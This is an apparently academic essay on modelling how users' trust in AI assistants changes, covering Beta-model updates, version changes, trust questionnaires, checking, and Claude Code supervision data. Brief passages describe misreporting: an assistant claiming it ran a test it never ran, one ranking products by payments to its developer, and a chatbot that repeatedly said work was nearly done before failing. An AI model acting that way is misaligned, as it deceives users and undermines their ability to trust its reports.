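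$$\frac{80 + 0.95n}{100 + n}$$

Trust reaches 0.90 only when $n = 200$, which would take someone who asks one question a week almost four years. The delay does more harm when the new version is less accurate than the old one. If the new version is right only 60% of the time, trust takes 100 answers to fall to 0.70, and about 40 of those answers will be wrong.

A forgetting factor is the usual remedy. It is a number $\lambda$ below 1 that shrinks both counts before each new result comes in:

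$$\alpha_i = \lambda\,\alpha_{i-1} + w_s\,p_i, \qquad \beta_i = \lambda\,\beta_{i-1} + w_f\,(1-p_i)$$

Jøsang and Ismail's reputation system discounts older ratings by a factor $\lambda$ because a seller's behaviour may change. If $\lambda = 0.95$ and each answer adds 1 to the count of either right answers ($\alpha$) or wrong answers ($\beta$), the two counts together settle at $1/(1-0.95) = 20$. A user with a trust of 0.80 then has $\alpha = 16$ and $\beta = 4$. If the new version is right 95% of the time, the user's expected trust after $n$ more answers is $0.95 - 0.15 \times 0.95^n$, which passes 0.90 after about 22 answers.

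Once the total has settled at 20, the update becomes

$$\hat{t}_i = 0.95\,\hat{t}_{i-1} + 0.05\,p_i$$

This is the simplest form of the old linear rule, and it gives late results the same weight as early ones. That is an advantage when the system may have changed since yesterday.

The cost is that the forgetful model also throws away good evidence when nothing has changed.

| | No forgetting ($\alpha = 80$, $\beta = 20$) | Forgetting factor 0.95 ($\alpha = 16$, $\beta = 4$) |
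|---|---|---|
| New version right 95% of the time: answers until trust reaches 0.90 | 200 | 22 |
| New version right 60% of the time: answers until trust falls to 0.70 | 100 | 14 |
| No change: trust after three failures in a row | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| No change: typical distance of trust from 0.80 (standard deviation) | 0.02 at most | 0.06 |

An assistant that is right 80% of the time will, by chance alone, fail three times in a row about once every 155 answers. The forgetful user reacts almost as if a worse version had replaced it. The same user gives too little weight to rare but serious errors. If an assistant invents a court ruling once in 200 answers, the user gives the last invention almost no weight by the time the next one comes.

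No single value of $\lambda$ suits everyone, because the trust model discounts older experience with each new answer, while companies change versions on a schedule that doesn't depend on how often a person uses the assistant. A programmer who makes a hundred requests a day would forget most of what they had learned about the assistant by the end of the day, even if it hadn't changed. The person who asks one question a week would still need five months to catch up with the new version, and another might be out by then.

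The user could also forget only when the system changes. If they cut both counts to a fifth on the day of the update, from 80 and 20 to 16 and 4, and forget nothing afterwards, trust reaches 0.90 after 40 answers and then becomes steady again. This describes a person who treats a new version as partly a new system. It works only if they notice the change, and it leaves trust at 0.80 on the day of the update, so it can't describe someone who expects the new version to be better before trying it.

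### What an update does to a user's knowledge

Researchers studied updates to AI advisors before chatbots were common. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) hired online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. In each of 150 rounds, a worker could accept Marvin's verdict, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the answer computed for no gain or loss. At 80% accuracy, accepting every verdict earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to discover where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

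After 75 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, the new errors fell within the old pattern (for example, only small blue squares), and they earned more than they would have without the update. For others, Marvin began to fail on new kinds of object. These workers earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin because they had to relearn its weaknesses.

The Beta model can't represent this loss. It contains only overall accuracy, which went up, so the update appears to be an improvement. But accuracy can rise from 80% to 85% with very different amounts of change. At one extreme, 5% of answers go from wrong to right and the rest stay the same. At the other, every old error disappears and 15% of answers become newly wrong, so the assistant's correctness changes on 35% of questions. *RADE* (2026) proposes a related measure for developers, the share of requests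 on which two consecutive versions produce different kinds of outcome, such as answering or declining. This measure misses changes in the content of an answer, which are often what a user cares about.

An update can improve a model overall yet make it fail on many cases it used to get right. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 200 examples, then retrained them on 5,000. In one case, predicting deaths in hospital, the second classifier was clearly better overall but got only 40% of the first one's correct cases right. Modern language models are very different from these classifiers, so we can infer little about them from that figure. But the cause applies more generally, because ordinary training rewards accuracy without separately rewarding a model for staying right on the cases its predecessor got right.

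A model that treats trust as a function over tasks could represent an update as an increase in the user's uncertainty about every task, so that the next results change the user's trust more. The Marvin game doesn't show whether people actually become less certain after an update. The workers learned the result of every round, and the researchers measured their earnings, not their trust.

People may also wrongly take an update for an improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct the moves of a simple agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds, most participants watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had warned them that updates could make the agent worse. When an update made the agent worse across a set of 18 boards, participants who had watched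 both versions on the board they had just corrected chose the better, older version only 42.0% of the time. Those who had watched a board on which the two versions differed most chose it 72.7% of the time.

Solomon and colleagues attribute the poor result to a belief that feedback always helps. That may be part of the explanation, but an update can improve the agent on one board and make it worse on the others, so some participants may have correctly judged what they saw. A chatbot user faces the same difficulty when a new version does better on the first few questions they try, and they can rarely compare the two versions side by side.

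### Do users treat a new version as a new system?

The most direct evidence on behaviour comes from chat logs. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied the phrases people put around a request, such as "can you help me", in about 140,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users' habits settled within three to five sessions. But when 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording in the first few sessions differed from their recent habits about as much as a beginner's wording varies between sessions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a new model can lead users to start exploring again.

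If trust follows the same pattern, people discount their old evidence when they change models. This inference is shaky because the measure compares sessions before the switch with sessions after it, so a user who moved from one fixed phrase to another would also score highly without exploring. These users may also have saved different work for the new model, and they chose it knowingly, unlike people whose model is updated silently.

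When the company makes the choice, users can react with hostility. Huiqian Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines posts by people who objected to losing GPT-4o. Many described it as more dependable than GPT-5, and one wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." These users clearly saw GPT-5 as a different system, but their complaints were as much about attachment and lost choice as about whether its answers were right. The change they perceived may also differ from what actually changed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that users called the newer models "cold" and "robotic" before any published study had tested those claims.

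Two large analyses of Reddit cover more than this episode. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analysed 230,576 posts from November 2022 to June 2025. Crowdworkers labelled a sample for trust and distrust, and a language model labelled the full set. Overall, 31% of posts expressed trust, 26% distrust and 41% neither. Trust rose in mid-2023, after the releases of GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA 2, and distrust spiked around an OpenAI developer event that November. But in most months, trust stayed at roughly 30% to 35% of posts and distrust at 20% to 30%.

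This steadiness does not show that individual users' trust levelled off, because the analysis does not follow individuals. The share of trusting posts can stay flat while thousands of people change their minds in opposite directions, or while newcomers replace those who have lost interest. Some posts do describe what seemed to the user to be a silent change. One reads, "Simple prompts that have always worked are now suddenly misinterpreted by ChatGPT." The post does not show whether the model had changed or the writer had met ordinary random variation. Even when Chen, Zaharia and Zou repeated the same questions to a single version of each model, the answers differed 2.8% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 7.0% of the time for GPT-4.

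*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared posts from equal periods before and after each release, drawn from a collection of 668,063 posts. It measured whether posts were positive or negative, which is less specific than trust.

| Release | Change in positive posts (percentage points) | Change in negative posts (percentage points) |
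|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

No fixed bonus or penalty for novelty would fit all four releases, and the reasons for the changes also differed. After GPT-5, complaints about forced upgrades, inconsistent behaviour and declining performance all rose, while Claude 4 launched alongside the general release of a popular coding tool. DeepSeek R1 drew complaints about errors and downtime, but the number of posts about DeepSeek rose from 119 to 2,253, so most of the people posting after the release can't have been reporting a change of mind.

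There seems to be no study that asks the same people to rate their trust in an assistant before and after its model changes. In the Beta model, the new version's first failure lowers trust more if the user has discounted their experience with the old version. If a user with counts of 80 and 20 carries them over in full, the failure lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.79. If the user has cut the counts to a fifth, it lowers trust to 0.76. A company that knows when each user switched could look for this difference, as long as it also knew which failures the users had noticed.

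## Trust, reliance and checking as separate quantities

Such a company would have logs of what its users did, but no ratings of how much they trusted the assistant. To infer trust from the logs, it would have to assume the fifth premise, that performance drives trust and that a single rating or behaviour reveals it. Either half of this premise can be false on its own. A user may lose trust in an assistant that has made no mistakes, or keep checking the answers of an assistant they trust.

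### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, divide a person's perceived trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is how much the person seems to want to do good to the one trusting them. Integrity is adherence to principles that the one trusting them finds acceptable. Trust itself is a willingness to be vulnerable to that person, and it depends both on their perceived trustworthiness and on how readily someone trusts others in general. The three parts of trustworthiness roughly correspond to the performance, purpose and process that Lee and See distinguish for machines.

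An assistant might compare phones accurately but list first the ones whose makers pay its developer. A user who found out would probably doubt its benevolence more than its ability. If an assistant says it ran a test that it never ran, the user has reason to doubt its integrity, even if the program it wrote works.

Neither discovery changes $\alpha$ or $\beta$ in the Beta model, because the user had already counted the phone recommendation and the working program as successes and no new failure has occurred. Even when there is a failure, the model doesn't record which part of trustworthiness it concerns. Users may not be able to tell. The participants in the study by Jones and colleagues, for example, could not distinguish error from deception.

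*A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) notes that the three parts can vary independently, and that ability may matter most in technical tasks and integrity in ethically sensitive ones. A general-purpose assistant does both kinds of work, so the same lie about a test might hardly affect a user's trust in its translations but end their trust in its advice on a family dispute.

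### What trust questionnaires for language models measure

Researchers test whether users make these distinctions by asking many people to rate a list of statements. They apply factor analysis to group statements whose ratings rise and fall together across people. Each group, or factor, may reflect a separate belief.

Three recent studies used questionnaires to measure trust in language models or generative AI. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, wrote eight statements about people's feelings towards language models and their judgements of the models' competence. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, began with 14 statements on ability, benevolence, integrity, social and emotional skill, and transparency. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The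 persuasive power of large language models*, used an existing questionnaire based on the three parts of Mayer and colleagues' model.

| Questionnaire | People analysed | Statements kept | Factors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-In-LLMs Index | 521 US users of language models | 6 of 8 | Closeness, reliance | "I tend to trust LLMs more than other people" |
| Scale of public trust in China | 934 adults | 10 of 14 | Instrumental, relational and transparency-grounded trust | "Generative AI tools can show care and warmth toward me" |
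| Trust in AI Scale | 403 US adults | 11 of 11 | Functionality trust, human-like trust | The named chatbot "is likely reliable" |

Integrity did not form a separate factor in either study that measured it, and it grouped with a different trait in each. In China, the statements about integrity grouped mainly with those about ability, as did two of the three about benevolence, and Lai and colleagues dropped all four. In the US, benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.97, so Liu and colleagues merged them into human-like trust. The difference may come from the wording of the statements as much as from the respondents.

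The two factors in the Trust-In-LLMs Index are hardly distinct either, since they correlate at 0.94. De Duro and colleagues kept them apart partly because earlier theory separates feelings from judgements. They also dropped the only statement about accuracy, that language models mostly work "with competence and precision, without hallucinations", because it was related to both factors about equally. Accuracy may still affect trust, but without that statement the index is awkward to use for tracking how trust responds to errors. One of the remaining statements is about investing time in better prompts, which a user might do because the first answers are poor.

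The Chinese scale has a different problem. Its three transparency statements are conditional, for example "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs", so someone who trusts these tools very little could agree strongly. Suppose a tool invents a reference, and a user's instrumental trust falls from 4 to 3 while their agreement with the transparency statements rises from 3 to 4. The overall score, which averages the three factors, stays the same even though the user now trusts the tool less and wants sources more. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the conditional wording may measure something different from the other statements. When they related all three factors to how often people used AI, people with higher transparency scores used it less.

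There is little agreement on what such a questionnaire should contain. Lai and colleagues list eight others from 2025 and 2026, whose components range from competence and reliability to attachment, faith and emotional validation. A trust-dynamics model fitted to scores on one questionnaire may not predict scores on another.

The high correlations don't show that a single number is enough, because factor analysis of a single survey describes how people differ from one another, not how one person's trust changes. If people who like AI rate everything about it highly and people who dislike it rate everything low, ability and benevolence will seem inseparable. A person could still lose faith in one and not the other after learning about the paid phone rankings.

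An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that human-like trust and functionality trust can vary separately. They introduced a chatbot to 403 US adults as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Both were GPT-4o. Before talking to it, participants in the Chinese condition reported lower human-like trust, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the same functionality trust. The Beta model could represent this difference through its starting values $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$, but it would need a separate pair for each kind of trust.

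The chatbot then argued against each participant's opinion on government surveillance or social media for three rounds. Average agreement with the position it defended rose from 25 to 36 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the increase did not differ reliably between the labels. Liu and colleagues conclude that people withhold social trust from a rival country's AI but still accept its arguments. However, the comparison is not sensitive enough to rule out an influence of human-like trust on persuasion. If trust and persuasion correlated at 0.3, a trust gap of 0.26 standard deviations would produce a persuasion gap of only about 0.08, and the study was designed to detect gaps of 0.28 or more.

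Trust can change for reasons unrelated to what the assistant does for the user. One of the 68 students and teachers Lai and colleagues interviewed at a high school distrusted generative AI in general because developers had trained it on artists' work without permission. A person's trust may fall after they learn this from the news, even though there was no interaction to enter into the trust model.

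### Errors that do not reduce use

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* that models of trust no longer explain how people use chatbots. They studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants first kept a video diary of three notable experiences with AI. The researchers then interviewed them for about two hours in their homes or offices. They interviewed some for another hour together with a friend or relative, and interviewed 12 participants again remotely.

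Most participants said chatbots had made them more capable of shaping their own lives, which Beacock and colleagues call a gain in agency. Among people who felt this, even serious errors did little to reduce use. One business owner had asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the slides herself. She kept using it because she felt it had also helped her leave a religious cult and become more like the person she wanted to be. A medical student laughed off an invented figure in some investment advice, saying his trust couldn't be broken because he "never had it in the first place."

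Beacock and colleagues infer that users judge the chatbot more by how it makes them feel about themselves than by how reliable it is. If so, the Beta model counts the wrong events, because a conversation that leaves someone more confident would affect their judgment of the chatbot even if half the facts in it were false.

However, these cases are mostly about reliance, and a model of trust can explain them if it also includes what the user has to gain. Suppose a good result is worth $G$ to the user and a bad one costs $L$. If trust $\hat{t}$ is the expected chance of a good result, using the assistant is worthwhile when

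$$\hat{t}\,G > (1-\hat{t})\,L, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \hat{t} > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If $G$ is four times $L$, the threshold is 0.2. A user with $\alpha = 4$, $\beta = 2$ and $w_f = 2$ starts with a trust of 0.67, and their trust would fall below the threshold only after eight failures in a row. An observer who saw only that the user kept coming back would conclude that the first seven failures had made no difference. The medical student's remark fits this explanation well, since he describes low trust and frequent use.

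In one case from the study, an error did change behaviour. When ChatGPT could not solve a task, a salesman switched to DeepSeek, a rival chatbot, which solved it at once. He still used AI daily, but he had relied less on ChatGPT and more on DeepSeek.

The choice of participants may also explain some of the apparent tolerance. The researchers recruited active daily users, so they would have missed people who had quit because of errors. They acknowledge that the sample is small and unrepresentative, that interviews cannot establish causes, and that agents were not yet widespread in 2025. Google funded the research and employs several of the authors. The interviews are good evidence that people can keep using a system they don't regard as reliable, but without repeated trust ratings, they can't show whether errors left trust itself unchanged.

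Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, argue that more capable and interactive systems have challenged the older picture of a human supervising a well-defined task. A relational account of trust in automation starts from the exchange between person and machine. It covers the situation in which the person decides, how each side interprets the other's signals, the order of their moves and the strategies behind them. On this account, designers' main goal should shift from calibrating trust to making automation respond to the person.

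Before booking a flight, an assistant might ask which of two airports the user prefers. The Beta model leaves out this question because there is no result yet. This is a real gap, and a relational account would fill it by including the question as part of how trust develops. But the relational account is a way of framing the problem and has no rule for computing the next level of trust. Forecasting ratings would still require an equation, perhaps one that counts the assistant's questions and explanations as events alongside its results.

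### Checking as a routine

A record of how often people check an assistant's work could replace trust ratings only if people checked more when they trusted it less. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) tested for this link in a survey of 153 chatbot users, most of whom were students and two thirds of whom were daily users. On a five-point scale, 37% agreed that they generally trust the chatbot's answers, and 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. The correlation between the two answers was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

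Pyae concludes that checking is a routine, like proofreading, and is compatible with trust. One respondent wrote that they usually trusted the chatbot when it had all the necessary data, but always checked its response.

This makes sense if checking depends on what is at stake. Let $c$ be the cost of a check that would reveal any error, and $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong answer. Checking pays when

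$$(1-\hat{t})\,L > c$$

Suppose a lawyer is 95% sure that a ruling cited by an assistant exists. Looking it up takes $20 worth of time, and citing an invented ruling would cost $10,000. The expected loss without a check is $500, so the lawyer should look it up. Checking is worthwhile unless the lawyer is more than 99.8% sure. Someone who is only 60% sure of a film's release date may reasonably not check it. A researcher who treated checking as a sign of distrust would wrongly conclude that the lawyer was the less trusting of the two.

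Pyae's respondents chose what to check, with 68% saying they always verify factual content, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. Similarly, students and teachers interviewed by Lai and colleagues were more willing to skip checking when they used AI for drafts and entertainment than when they used it for news or specialised knowledge.

The correlation of 0.01 includes five respondents who gave the same answer to all ten rated questions, which suggests that they weren't reading the questions. Without these five, the correlation was −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. Pyae also measured trust and checking with one question each, and noise in the answers pulls correlations towards zero. If only 60% of the variation in each answer reflected real differences between people, a true correlation of −0.3 would appear as −0.18. The survey therefore rules out a strong tendency for trusting people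 to check less, but not a modest one.

It also compares different people at one moment, while a trust-dynamics model describes changes in one person. Each user might check less as their trust grows, even if trust and checking are uncorrelated across users. Checking can also raise trust when it confirms good answers. These opposite effects could cancel out in a survey.

Other ways of intervening are even harder to interpret as distrust. People who more often asked the chatbot to rephrase its answers, felt more comfortable correcting it, or preferred to approve its actions in advance reported slightly *more* trust, with correlations between 0.19 and 0.23. These links are not robust, because rank correlations, which are less sensitive to extreme answers, were only 0.12 to 0.14 and not statistically significant. In the Trust-In-LLMs Index, agreement with "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall,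 the last word is always mine" is also associated with higher trust. De Duro and colleagues suspect that people responded mainly to the first half of the sentence, but respondents may have agreed with both halves.

A company's logs don't record most checks. If a user looks up a ruling in a legal database or asks a colleague, the chat contains only the model's answer and perhaps a new question. The log for a user who checked and found no mistake can look the same as the log for one who never checked.

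### Auto-approval and interruptions both rise

Coding agents leave better records because much of the user's supervision takes place inside the product. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can edit files and run commands. Users can approve each action in advance, or turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

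The first trend alone suggests that trust grows with use, and the second alone suggests that it shrinks. A model with a single level of trust could fit either trend, but not both if more trust always means more auto-approval and fewer interruptions. Researchers who had recorded only one of the two behaviours would have missed this conflict, and their conclusion would have depended on which behaviour they chose.

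Anthropic attributes the pattern to a change in how people supervise. A new user who reviews each action before approving it can refuse a bad one, and so rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and interrupts when something goes wrong.

This gives a defender of the single trust level a good reply. Trust might determine which mode a person chooses, while the mode determines how often they interrupt. Let $m$ be the share of work done under auto-approval, $i_s$ the interruption rate under step-by-step approval and $i_a$ the rate under auto-approval. The overall rate is

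$$I = (1-m)\,i_s + m\,i_a$$

In a hypothetical example, users interrupt 2% of turns under step-by-step approval and 17% under auto-approval. If $m$, the share of turns under auto-approval, is 0.2, the overall rate is $0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 17\% = 5\%$. If $m$ rises to 0.4, the overall rate is $0.6 \times 2\% + 0.4 \times 17\% = 8\%$. The change of mode alone would then produce most of the observed increase, and with rates of 1% and 21% it would produce all of it.

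The overall interruption rate can even rise while people interrupt less in each mode. If growing trust cut both modes' rates by a tenth, to 1.8% and 15.3%, the overall rate would still rise from 5% to 7.2%. Interruptions would then indicate distrust within each mode, but the overall rate would increase as trust grew.

If the reply is right, users can still have a single trust level, but one behaviour is not enough to measure it. Researchers cannot interpret an interruption rate without knowing which mode the user was in. The calculation also assumes that sessions in both modes have the same number of turns, because Anthropic measured auto-approval by session and interruptions by turn. Researchers could test the explanation by following the same users over time to see whether they interrupt less within each mode as they gain experience.

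Trust may not have caused the shift to auto-approval. At the time of the study, the product asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the setting, so some people may just have learned how to change it. Users who reach 750 sessions are also unusually keen and may have differed from the others from the start. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode by default since August 14, 2026, so auto-approval on those plans no longer shows that the user chose it.

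Interruptions have other causes too. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 of them. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. The last two groups of interruptions hardly suggest distrust. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance regardless of how much the users trust the agent.

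The agent's behaviour also matters, as a relational account would suggest. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. If a new version asked more questions, users might interrupt it less without trusting it more.

The way researchers count interventions can change the apparent trend. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with trust growing as performance improves, but neither this result nor the rise from 5% to 9% measures trust directly. The two results don't contradict each other, because the fall is in a count per session over time, whereas the rise is in a rate per turn across users with different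 amounts of experience.

Most of this evidence comes from software engineering, where people can run a program to see whether it works. Anthropic suggests that the shift from approval to monitoring may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it. A user who can't tell whether a contract is sound would have little reason to interrupt an agent drafting it, even if they trusted the agent very little.

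### Which of fifty steps should change trust?

Suppose an agent takes fifty steps to add a feature to a program, reading files, editing them and running tests, and the program then crashes. The Beta model adds $w_f$ to $\beta$, but this doesn't identify the step at fault, which the user might want to know before deciding what to stop trusting the agent with. Dividing the credit or blame for a final result among the actions that led to it is called credit assignment.

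Whether the user counts steps or tasks already makes a large difference. If each step succeeds with a probability of 0.99 and a single bad step ruins the task, the agent completes only

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

of its tasks. With equal weights for successes and failures, a user who counts tasks will settle at a trust of 0.61, and one who counts steps will settle at 0.99. Both are well calibrated for what they count. But neither figure can serve directly as trust in a ten-step task, which the same agent completes 90% of the time.

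The number of events a person counts also affects how fast their trust changes. Someone who approves each action and counts it separately adds fifty events to the model per task, while someone who looks only at the result adds one. After ten tasks, a new event will barely change the first user's trust but will still noticeably change the second's. Switching to auto-approval could therefore make a person's trust change more easily, even if the agent performs no differently.

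Blaming all fifty steps equally would be simple but usually unfair. Suppose 49 of the steps were routine, each with a 0.5% chance of error, and one was difficult, with a 20% chance. If exactly one step went wrong, the probability that it was the difficult one is

$$\frac{0.2/0.8}{0.2/0.8 + 49 \times 0.005/0.995} \approx 0.50$$

The difficult step was forty times as likely to fail as any single routine step, but there were enough routine steps that together they account for half the blame. A careful user who kept separate failure counts for different kinds of work would add half a failure to the count for difficult steps and spread the other half over the routine ones, about 1% of a failure each. Most people won't do this calculation and may well blame the step where the crash appeared, although an edit thirty steps earlier caused it.

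Supervision complicates the division further. A user who approved the faulty edit may accept some of the blame, as they might after writing a faulty prompt. If the agent makes a mistake and repairs it three steps later, a user who was watching may count one failure and one success, while a user who sees only the finished program counts one success. If the user interrupts at step 20 to supply a missing fact, nobody learns whether the agent would have found it without help. The trust model then has no final result as input, although the user may have learned a good deal about the agent.

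A modeller could avoid all this by treating the whole task as one event. That may be enough to predict whether someone will give the agent another task of the same kind and length, but it won't predict when they will step in during the task, because that depends on what they think of the current step.

Testing any rule for dividing the blame requires records that connect each step to its task. Anthropic has these records for Claude Code, where it can follow a task from start to finish. For agents that other companies build on its models, Anthropic sees individual actions but can't reliably link them into sessions, so it can't reliably trace a failure back to the steps that came before it.

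## Early attempts to model trust in language-model assistants

Product records rarely show what users believed, so researchers who model trust in question-answering systems and chatbots have mostly collected their own data. In the best-tested attempts, as in the memory experiment, people answer closed questions with an assistant's help and see the right answer each time. A few others follow people through open-ended work or use simulated users instead.

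### Five confident mistakes

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had 297 people judge a simulated question-answering system. Each person saw 60 questions, each with the system's answer and its confidence as a percentage. For each question, they decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned whether they had won. The researchers first tried real trivia questions, but some participants looked up the answers to earn more, so the researchers switched to invented questions that nobody could answer because key information was missing.

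The system was normally right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, so confidence was a good guide to whether an answer was right. For one group, the answers to questions 11 to 15 were all wrong and came with confidence of 70% to 100%. The system then went back to normal. Over the last 20 questions, this group judged 90% of the answers correctly, compared with 92% for people who had seen no confident mistakes, but they still bet less, an average of 5.3 cents compared with 6.8.

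The Beta model can produce lasting damage of this kind if we count each ordinary answer as a success, because its confidence was informative, and each confident mistake as a failure. The example user with $\alpha = 4$, $\beta = 2$, $w_s = 1$ and $w_f = 2$ reaches a trust of 0.88 after ten ordinary answers and falls to 0.54 after the five mistakes. By question 60, trust recovers to 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a user who saw no confident mistakes. But modeled trust rises throughout the last 45 questions, while the real bets were flat, at 5.4 cents up to question 40 and 5.3 cents after it.

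The model does worse if a success means a correct answer, as in the drone experiments. Another group saw correct answers to questions 11 to 15, but with a displayed confidence of only 10% to 40%. This group later bet less than people who had seen only ordinary answers, though the effect was smaller than after confident mistakes. Under the model, five successes in a row should have raised their trust. These participants had learned to doubt the displayed confidence, which a count of right and wrong answers doesn't include.

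Bets are also an imperfect measure of trust. Participants stood to win as much as they could lose on each bet, so to maximize their average earnings, they should have bet the full 10 cents whenever they were more than 50% sure. A 5-cent bet therefore reflects caution about losing money as well as doubt about the system, which may be why bets stayed low after people's judgement had recovered.

In a further experiment, 62 people saw a mix of trivia and mathematics questions, and the confident mistakes occurred in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. The second drop is about 0.56 times the first, which matches the Gaussian model of trust over tasks with equal uncertainty about both subjects and a correlation of 0.56 between them.

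That figure can't safely be applied to a chatbot's emails and arithmetic. Both subjects had the same confidence display, so participants may reasonably have assumed that if it was faulty for one, it was faulty for the other. They had also just lost money, which could make people bet less on anything. The result does agree with Soh and colleagues' finding that distrust of a robot spreads to other tasks in a weakened form.

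### What past answers add to a prediction

Dhuliawala and colleagues also trained several statistical models to predict what a person would do next, and tested them on people left out of the training data. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted whether the person would accept the system's answer, and its average error in predicting the bet.

| Model | Correct predictions of acceptance | Average error in the bet |
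|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 69.2% | 3.2 cents |
| Random forest, displayed confidence only | 81.8% | 2.9 cents |
| Regression with the person's history | 82.0% | 2.1 cents |
| Random forest with the person's history | 82.8% | 2.0 cents |
| Simple neural network with the person's history | 82.9% | 1.9 cents |
| Recurrent neural network | 85.0% | 1.8 cents |

The recurrent network, which processes the whole sequence of events, beats the constant guess by 15.8 percentage points. Displayed confidence alone accounts for 12.6 of those points, so most of the improvement has little to do with trust dynamics. Adding a summary of the person's past bets and decisions improves the random forest by only one more point. The recurrent network beats that random forest by about two points, or some 23 of the 1,080 answers in a test set from 18 people.

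Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that the history of interaction is key to predicting trust. The evidence for this is stronger for bets, where including history cut the random forest's error from 2.9 to 2.0 cents. However, the most informative part of that history was the person's average bet so far. A model using this average can reflect that some people bet high and others low without capturing how trust responds to a mistake. No model in the comparison uses only the average past bet, so the comparison doesn't show how much the sequence of successes and failures contributes.

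### Trust as a hidden state

Another approach is never to ask about trust and to infer it from what people accept. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, did this with a hidden Markov model. It assumes that a person is always in one of a few trust states, which nobody can observe, and that each state makes accepting advice more or less likely. One equation gives the probability of moving to state $z_t$ and another the probability of accepting the advice:

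$$P(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, x_t, e_{t-1}), \qquad P(\text{accept} \mid z_t, x_t, e_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ describes the current case and its stakes, and $e_{t-1}$ records whether the person accepted the previous advice and whether that advice was right. In this model, trust jumps between levels with some probability, whereas the Beta model changes it by a calculated amount.

The data came from 245 online workers who each judged, for 20 people, whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year, using details such as age, education and occupation. A conventional machine-learning model, not a language model, gave advice that was right in 15 of the 20 cases. Workers learned the correct answer after each case. They gained 10 points for a right decision and lost either 5 or 20 for a wrong one, depending on their group.

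A version with three states fitted best. It predicted individual decisions better than standard machine-learning methods, a model in which people weigh expected gains and losses, and an older type of linear trust equation. The linear equation sometimes matched it in predicting what share of the group would accept, but was significantly worse for individuals. Trust also seemed steadier when mistakes carried a higher penalty, with people 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points more likely to stay in the state they were in.

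It is less certain that the hidden states represent trust. Li and colleagues labelled them low, medium and high by how often people in each state accepted advice. People in the high state who had just accepted advice were 15 points more likely to stay there if it had been right, which is consistent with trust. But people in the low state who had accepted advice were 23 points less likely to move up to medium if it had been right than if it had been wrong, which would be strange if the states represented trust. The previous result also affects acceptance directly in this model, so the states may partly offset that effect. People in the low state also seldom accept advice, which would make the estimates for them noisy.

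The workers answered each case only once, after seeing the advice. A worker who would have given the same answer alone therefore counts as having accepted the advice, and a run of easy cases on which worker and machine agree could look like growing trust.

Asking people what they believe avoids this ambiguity. Biswas and colleagues had participants use one simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and pictures. They compared each change in a participant's estimate of the assistant's accuracy with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. Across 3,430 changes, the estimates moved in the right direction but on average only 52% as far as the rule prescribes.

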